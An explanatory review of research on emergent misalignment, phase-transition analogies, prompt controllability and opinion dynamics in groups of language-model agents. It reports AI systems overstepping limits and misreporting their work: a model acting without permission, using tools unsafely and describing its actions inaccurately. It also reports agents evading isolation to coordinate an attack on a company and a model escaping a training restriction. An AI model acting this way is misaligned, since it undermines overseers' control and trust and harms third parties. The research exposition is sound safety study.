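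Two controls helped to identify the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code alone wasn't responsible. When the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). These examples are almost identical, token by token, to the original flawed-code examples, but only the originals imply an intention to harm the user.

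Later replications gave mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, both with over 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed. In Nadaf's test of a model with 14 billion weights, training on the educational version, meant as a control, led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code.

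Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the coding task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly more misaligned than its control. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, engineers could have stopped training early enough to avoid a significant effect while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. But a test that finds no significant effect can still miss a rare one. They scored 720 completions per model, and a behaviour with a true rate of 0.4% would be absent from 720 independent completions about 5% of the time.

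### Looking for an order parameter

Density is a good order parameter for boiling water because it jumps at the boiling point. The right quantity to measure in a language model is much less clear, so Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, developed a method that doesn't require choosing one first. They vary a setting in small steps and compare the probabilities of the model's outputs just below and just above each value. One measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If a model answers only "True" or "False", and the probability of "True" is 90% below some value and 20% above it, the difference is 0.7. A peak in this measure marks a possible transition.

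They tested it by asking models whether a number was larger than 42 and varying the number. For one model trained to follow instructions, the measure peaked at 42, as it should. When the prompt was only a number, the outputs of the Pythia models changed abruptly between 2020 and 2021, probably because these models represent 2020 as one token and 2021 as two. An abrupt change in output can therefore have a trivial cause. The researchers use "phase transition" for any sudden change in behaviour, so a peak doesn't show that the change would sharpen in larger systems.

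In 2025 two of the same physicists, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, applied this approach to emergent misalignment. They divided the total change in the model's output into separate aspects, each with its own order parameter. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Someone who monitored only the total would mostly be measuring style. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, adds that behaviour changed well after the size of the gradient peaked, so the peak might serve as an early warning.

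*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on such warnings. Rao and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Earlier work had reported that the weights change direction sharply as misalignment sets in. Rao and colleagues saw a sharp turn in the first phase but not the later ones, and these signals didn't consistently match the model's behaviour.

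Just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model, which then resisted further risky training. Rao and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for this result, which was that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

A single number may also not be enough to describe misalignment. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had changed. For example, earlier work they cite found that training on insecure code led mainly to seeking control and violating privacy, whereas training on incorrect advice led to harmful recommendations. Magnetization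 describes a magnet well because the magnet's spins can only align "up" or "down", but no comparable single quantity has emerged for misalignment.

### Temperature, fine-tuning and changes to activations

Engineers don't need an order parameter to influence a model, because several settings have known effects. The simplest is the sampling temperature T. The network gives each possible next token a score z, and the program picks a token with probability proportional to

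e^(z/T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and at T = 2 they are 0.75 and 0.25. Lowering the temperature reliably suppresses unlikely tokens, but if the harmful token is the most likely one, the program picks it even more often.

The formula is the same as for a magnet, but *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) points out that a language model applies it to each token given the previous ones, while in a magnet it applies to whole states. Suppose a text can start with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, ten continuations are equally likely, and after B there is only one. The likeliest whole text then starts with B, with probability 0.4 against 0.06 for each other text. A magnet cooled towards zero temperature would settle in the equivalent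 state, but a language model at zero temperature picks A. Arnold and colleagues also found that, if the energy of a text is minus the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, a model's average energy can fall as the temperature rises, which is impossible for a magnet in equilibrium.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior much more than adjusting its temperature can, but the side effects can spread widely, as in emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses in one class of models by 6.5%.

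A third method acts on activations, the numbers that units pass on while the model processes text. Nadaf had a model read identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one of a recklessly dangerous person and the other of a careful one. The answers were the same, so the differences in the activations reflected what the model had been told about the speaker. For each of four unrelated subjects, Nadaf summarised these differences by four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The directions for different subjects overlapped more than 600 times as much as random directions would.

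Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the shared directions from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made it misaligned without fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the directions play a causal role, at least in the one model tested. But removing them prevented misalignment by stopping the training from working, since the model didn't learn the narrow behaviour in the training data either. Changing the weights after fine-tuning didn't remove the misalignment.

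### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Most people can influence a model only through what they write to it. In 2023 researchers began to treat this as a problem in control theory, with the prompt as the input. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost certainly. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) studied the reachable set, which is the set of outputs that prompts can produce from a given starting text. For passages from Wikipedia, adding at most ten tokens could make the model output the correct next token more than 97% of the time. The paper also concluded that a prompt may be able to produce an output even if that output has a low probability. Developers therefore can't rely on the average loss to rule out an output.

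Kalman's test and structural controllability need a model of the links between units. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use only inputs and outputs. They divide the possible results into N categories and send the model randomly chosen requests. The chance of never seeing a result with probability p in m tries is (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of the N results is at most N times that. To keep this below δ, they need

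m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

With ten categories, 104 tries are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every result that has a probability of at least 5%. The procedure is then repeated from many conversation openings. A result counts as controllable if the requests can reach it from nearly all of these openings.

The guarantee needs no assumptions about what happens inside the model, but it doesn't cover results rarer than p. Finding every result with a probability of one in a million would take 5.3 million tries. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen kinds of request, opening and measurement, so another prompt might still produce a result labelled "unreachable".

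Cheng and colleagues found that models often failed simple tasks. They asked three small language models for stories with a given degree of formality from 0 to 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they were. None of the models was fully controllable within five turns without examples in the prompt, but two were when given five examples. The feedback often made the models overshoot the target.

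A model that can reach a value may still not produce it on request. Larger models could reach more of the scale, but one with 14 billion weights still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while choosing outputs at random would miss by 0.33. Results varied with the task, and one model that did poorly on formality was almost perfect at writing text of a given length. The best image generator was typically off by 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20. Cheng and colleagues conclude that engineers should test whether a model is controllable for each use instead of assuming it is.

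### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission, used external tools when it was unsafe to do so, and described its own actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some areas but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment involve a trade-off. Mint describes one between making a model persist with difficult tasks and stopping it from taking unauthorised actions.

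The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which it doesn't name. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives figures for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute tested in simulated computer networks. GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

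The decision shows that tests can reveal bad behavior before release, and that a more advanced model can behave worse than its predecessor. OpenAI ran the tests after it had built the model, so this is not an example of forecasting. None of these reports mentions a prediction of the model's behavior made before training, comparable to the forecast of GPT-4's loss, though they don't show that such a prediction was impossible.

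Behaviour as common as the simulated attacks is also easy to find. If it occurs in 29.2% of runs, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of including it at least once. A test of similar size would almost certainly miss behaviour that occurs once in a million runs.

Companies can also monitor models to try to control behavior they failed to predict. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around a restriction during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

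### Whether a theory of the units can help

Researchers who hope for a theory, including Simon and colleagues, expect it to identify the internal quantities that matter for oversight. Some evidence suggests that such quantities exist. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on a set of questions before fine-tuning it on harmful data. These activations accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions in how well aligned the answers were afterwards. Nadaf found that the direction of the first training step predicted, with a correlation of nearly 0.8, how much the model's preference for misaligned answers would shift on different questions over 375 steps. Testing only the model's outputs before training couldn't provide this information.

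The case against using internal signals is that most of the useful forecasts so far have been made without looking inside the model. Jones and colleagues need only the probabilities of outputs, and Cheng and colleagues need only the outputs themselves. Internal signals are also less specific than they first seem. Nadaf's first-step measure mostly identified questions on which the model's preferences shift easily after any fine-tuning, and it predicted shifts for the educational code too. Zhang and colleagues note that a model's earlier state can't determine the result by itself, since different training data produce different patterns of misalignment.

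Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that closed-box methods can show that control fails but not why, so they give engineers little help in repairing a model or predicting its behaviour in new circumstances. An explanation based on the model's internal workings might do both, but researchers have not agreed on one for emergent misalignment. One account is that the model treats flawed code as evidence about what kind of author it should imitate. Another is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported these explanations with different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

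Even the best internal evidence depends on more than the local rules. Every unit in Nadaf's model follows a known rule, but that rule does not identify the few directions that mattered among the 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf found them by describing a reckless speaker and a careful one in ordinary English.

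## Groups of language-model agents, from 2024

The units in the earlier calculations, such as spins and artificial neurons, follow rules that somebody wrote down. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools or exchanging messages, but its replies depend on billions of weights in a way that nobody can write as a short formula. To predict how a group of agents will behave, researchers therefore have to measure how a single agent responds and hope the result is simple.

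### Robots that build a chosen shape

The problem is easier for engineers who can choose the local rules. *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal, 2014) describes small robots that arrange themselves into a shape chosen in advance, although each can communicate only with others within about three robot diameters. The swarm had 1,024 robots, while most earlier swarms had fewer than 100, according to Robohub's *Thousand-robot swarm self-assembles into arbitrary shapes*.

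Four robots mark the origin of a coordinate system, and the rest carry a picture of the target shape. Each robot works out its position from its neighbours, moves along the edge of the group, and stops when it reaches a suitable place inside the shape. The swarm formed a star, a wrench and the letter K.

In the same year, Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal automated the choice of rules for a team of building robots modelled on termites. A user specifies a structure, and a program derives rules for each robot that guarantee the team will build it. The Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm* notes that nobody had yet demonstrated this method in a very large swarm.

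In both projects the designers started from the result they wanted, as Hopfield did with his memories. But real robots don't follow their rules perfectly. Some move more slowly than others or bump into their neighbours, so Rubenstein and colleagues had to add procedures to correct such problems. Nagpal says in *Autonomous robots* (2014) that "a simulation can only go so far", and that testing on real robots helped her team recognise failures that occur in large swarms.

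### Shared names and hidden biases

Nobody designs a language model's response to other agents in this way, so researchers have to discover how it behaves in a group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a simple game to study how a group settles on a convention. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. If the names match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees its last five encounters in its prompt but isn't told that it belongs to a group.

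Most tests used 24 agents and ten names, each a single letter. With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use the same name. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, and so did groups that could choose from the entire alphabet.

The names are interchangeable, so without a bias each would win equally often, just as a cooling magnet is equally likely to end up pointing up or down. In tests with only two names, Q and M, agents with no memory picked each about half the time. But M won all 40 runs with Meta's Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with the older Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude result is weak evidence of a bias, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

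Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents respond to their first few encounters. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent plays M while its partner plays Q, then plays Q while its partner plays M. It picks M next with a probability of 85%. If we swap the letters, it picks Q with a probability of only 45%, although an unbiased agent would have the same probability in both cases. By the third encounter, agents picked M about 56% of the time overall. Each success with M then makes M more likely in later encounters, until the whole group uses it.

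The researchers describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. But the individual agents do treat the two letters differently once they have some history. A test of an agent with an empty memory doesn't reveal this.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already settled on one name and introduced agents that always used the other. The table shows how many of these agents were needed to convert the rest, and what share of the group they made up.

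| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A group of Llama 3.1 agents that starts out agreeing on Q switches to M without outside influence. At the other extreme, overturning M in a group of Llama 2 agents takes a majority. The figures for Llama 3 aren't fully comparable with the others, because those agents remembered only three encounters and the researchers ran each test three times instead of ten.

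An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. The wide range among language models is evidence against a universal threshold. An engineer who wants to know how easily a group can be tipped has to measure the threshold for the particular model and convention.

### From one agent to a large group

The behaviour of a group can be calculated from the local rule if that rule can be measured completely. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for a naming game with two words. An agent that remembers five encounters has only 1,365 possible histories, including the shorter ones at the start of the game. For each history, the researchers read the probabilities of the two words directly from the model's output. They could then simulate a group from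 the resulting table of probabilities without running the model again, and the simulations closely matched the behaviour of groups of real agents.

For very large groups they used mean-field theory. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term accounts for agents that replace memory k after a new encounter, and the second for agents that acquire it. The equation describes this game well because the agents meet at random.

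In small groups, chance often decides which word the agents settle on, because a word that happens to get ahead early spreads quickly. As groups grow, these chance effects average out. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 63%, 72%, 98% and finally 100% of the runs as the groups grew. The size above which groups always settled on the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few very large groups of Llama agents never settled on either word.

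Large groups are therefore easier to predict, but only from the full table of responses. When agents had to choose between "her" and "his", the four models tested had nearly identical preferences before the game began. Yet in groups, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, compares the role of chance in groups of language-model agents to genetic drift, in which a trait can spread through a population without being useful. In Tanaka's theory, whether chance or weak biases decide the outcome depends on the size of the group, how much the agents communicate, how quickly they adapt and how uncertain they are.

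### Groups stuck on a view their agents don't favour

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found an even simpler local rule. They gave 50 agents a choice between two opinions. At each step, they told one randomly chosen agent what all the others had answered and asked for its own answer. If we count the opinions as +1 and −1 and write m for their average, the probability that the agent picks the first is close to

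½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is its bias towards the first opinion. This formula fitted nearly all combinations of nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions.

It is also the rule for a spin in the Curie–Weiss magnet, where β is one over the temperature and h is an outside field. The average opinion therefore settles at a solution of

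m = tanh(β(m + h))

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks its favoured opinion 69% of the time. But if nearly all the agents start with the other opinion, the group settles at m ≈ −0.87, where about 94% of them hold the opinion they don't favour, and it can stay there for a long time. With β = 2, a group can get stuck like this only if h is below about 0.27, and with β less than 1 it can't get stuck whatever the value of h.

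For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where the theory predicts that groups can get stuck. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with about 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The theory's boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

Temporary pressure can also have a permanent effect. On one question, De Marzo and colleagues put 35 agents with a fixed opinion into a group of 50 ordinary agents, then removed them. The ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 were gone. On another question, where the theory predicted that groups would recover, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers warn that "small numbers" of hostile agents could tip a group, but 35 out of 85 is a large minority.

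These experiments favor mean-field theory because every agent learns the opinions of the whole group, as the theory assumes. "Misalignment" here means only that a group holds the opposite opinion to the one its agents would reach if they started evenly split, whether or not that opinion is harmful.

### The communities in *Physics of Agents*

Agents in practical systems often receive messages from only a few others. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) therefore connected their agents in networks. Their main analysis covers 9,600 communities, each with 32 agents exchanging messages over eight rounds. The researchers used four language models, 60 questions and ten networks, and ran each combination four times.

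Forty of the questions were competition mathematics problems with two possible answers. For these, each agent received a worked solution to a different problem as its area of expertise. The other questions were political statements to agree or disagree with, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", and each agent received a description of a person whose views it should express.

Every link in a network was either friendly or unfriendly. The prompt sorted incoming messages into those from sources the agent "tends to agree with" and those from sources it "tends to disagree with". In each round, all the agents read their latest messages, answered the question again and wrote a two-sentence message for the next round. El and colleagues sampled five answers from each agent and took the majority as its opinion, +1 or −1.

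At first, an agent's five answers were often divided. Over the eight rounds, each agent's answers became more consistent, and most communities moved towards agreement or split into two firm camps. On mathematics, majorities switched from an incorrect answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. On politics, three of the four models drifted to the right. The share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini. These results may not hold for questions in general, because El and colleagues chose questions on which the agents' answers varied.

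### The update rule with three couplings

El and colleagues modelled each agent as a noisy spin. Let F be the sum of the opinions of an agent's friendly neighbours, and U the sum for its unfriendly neighbours. The probability that its next opinion is +1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = β₊F − β₋U + β₀(F + U) + g

The term g is the agent's own leaning on the question, which El and colleagues estimated from the text of its persona and the question. The coupling β₀ measures the pull of any neighbour, friendly or unfriendly. A friendly neighbour has an extra pull of β₊, for a total weight of β₀ + β₊, and an unfriendly one has a push of β₋, for a total weight of β₀ − β₋. The usual Ising rule has a single coupling, so friendly and unfriendly neighbours would have equal and opposite effects.

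As an example, take β₊ = 2.4, β₋ = 1.1 and β₀ = 0.6, which are rounded from the fit for GPT-4o-mini on political statements. Suppose an agent leans towards disagreeing, with g = −1. Two of its friendly neighbours agree with the statement and one disagrees, so F = 1. Its only unfriendly neighbour disagrees, so U = −1. Then

h = 2.4 × 1 − 1.1 × (−1) + 0.6 × (1 − 1) − 1 = 2.5

and the agent will agree with a probability of 92%. If one of the two friends that agree changes sides, F becomes −1, h falls to −3.5, and the probability drops to 3%. The calculation is only an illustration, because El and colleagues rescaled the inputs for fitting and don't state whether the published couplings apply to the original sums.

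Friendly links had much more influence than unfriendly ones in all four models. Unfriendly neighbours usually pulled weakly in the same direction as friendly ones, even though the agent was told that it tends to disagree with them. This helps explain why communities more often moved towards agreement than towards two opposing camps.

The rule comes from an energy function with symmetric links, as in Hopfield's network. But the agents all update at once, so Hopfield's proof that the network settles doesn't apply. Many agents did keep switching back and forth.

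### How accurate the predictions are

Most agents keep the same opinion from one round to the next, so a method that copies the current opinion can look accurate. For Gemma on mathematics, copying was right about 87% of the time. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy. They sorted the outcomes into four groups, according to whether the agent changed its opinion and whether its new opinion was +1 or −1, and averaged the accuracy across the groups. A method that always copies scores 50%, because it is right in the two groups where the agent kept its opinion and wrong in the other two.

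They fitted the rule on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The table shows the range of scores on random networks across the four models and both kinds of question.

| Method | One round ahead | From the opening opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the known opinion | 50% | 53–65% |
| Use only the persona and question | 45–61% | 45–61% |
| Add the average opinion of the community | 54–74% | 55–68% |
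| Use the network, with one coupling | 50–78% | 48–69% |
| Use the network, with three couplings | 75–86% | 61–77% |

The last column shows a harder test, in which the method has to predict all eight rounds from the opening opinions, so its errors can build up. The three-coupling rule scored highest in every comparison, but sometimes only slightly. On mathematics with new random networks, it scored 68.4% for Gemma, against 68.3% for the method that used only the community's average. For Llama 3.1, the scores were 60.8% and 60.5%. Knowing who was connected to whom added almost nothing to those long forecasts. It helped much more for GPT-4o-mini on political statements, where the scores were 77% and 57%.

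El and colleagues also tested the rule on three kinds of network that they had not used to fit it, although only with GPT-4o-mini. The rule's balanced accuracy was 85–98% for predictions one round ahead. For predictions from the opening opinions, it ranged from 60% on mathematics in triangular grids to 89% on politics in a more regular type of random network. The rule did best in every comparison except one, in which the version with one coupling was slightly better.

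El and colleagues used a continuous-time version of the rule for agents that updated at random times instead of all together, and measured its ordinary accuracy. On politics, the rule was right 80.4% of the time on familiar networks, compared with 78.3% for copying each agent's opening opinion. On mathematics, its advantage over copying was only about one percentage point.

The largest community had 64 agents, half running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When predicting one round ahead, the three-coupling rule scored 82% on politics and 80% on mathematics. Over the whole discussion, it scored 70% on politics and 67% on mathematics, where the simpler method based on the community's average scored 71%. El and colleagues fitted the rule afresh for this community and used the same network for fitting and testing. The experiment therefore shows that the same kind of formula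 works with newer models and a larger group, but it doesn't test whether couplings measured in small communities carry over to large ones.

### Fitted couplings and repeated runs

El and colleagues conclude that the collective behaviour of agents follows "compact and predictive dynamical laws". The predictions on new questions support part of this claim. But El and colleagues fitted the couplings to observed changes of opinion rather than deriving them from the language models. The couplings also vary widely between models. On political statements, β₊ was 2.39 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.44 for Gemma. Anyone who switches to a new model therefore has to run new communities of agents and refit the rule, much as they would have to refit a scaling law for the loss.

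The explanation for the improvement on mathematics has the same limitation. When El and colleagues fitted separate couplings for right and wrong neighbours, friendly neighbours had more influence if their answer was right. This describes how correct answers spread, but does not explain why they influence a language model more. The reason may lie in the content of the messages, which the rule leaves out.

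El and colleagues also compared their communities with magnets above and below the critical temperature. They added an artificial temperature to the fitted rule and found the value at which the average opinion fluctuated most. The communities were below this value for every model, which fits with opinions becoming firmer over time. But the test changed the noise only in the formula, not in the language models. The researchers call the result a finite-size analogue of a phase transition, and they did not check whether the transition sharpens in larger communities.

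Even a perfect rule of this type could not reliably predict the outcome for a single community. El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same personas, question and network, so only the random sampling of answers and messages differed. The runs often ended differently. One might keep its original majority while another reversed it or split.

They therefore also used the rule to predict how common each outcome would be. They classified communities into five types, such as those that kept a clear majority and those that switched to the opposite majority. The predicted share of each type differed from the actual share by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics, and by about 10 at most. The rule overestimated how many agents would switch back and forth, but these errors largely cancelled out within each community.

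Each question had two possible answers, the network stayed the same throughout a discussion, and agents saw only the latest messages. El and colleagues propose changing links, messages or opening opinions to see whether the fitted couplings predict the effect. Until someone runs these tests, the couplings are better evidence that a community can be forecast than that it can be controlled. The experiments with committed or stubborn agents are more informative about control because the researchers intervened in the groups.

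### When agents create their own links

Agents outside these experiments can do much more than choose between two answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a test in July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model that takes the communication network as given could not have predicted that the agents would start communicating.

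Researchers have also begun to study Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite work that found patterns on Moltbook typical of human social networks, and El and colleagues suggest applying their own analysis to its data. Moltbook would be a harder test of that analysis than their experiments, because agents on a social network can choose whom to answer and what to discuss.
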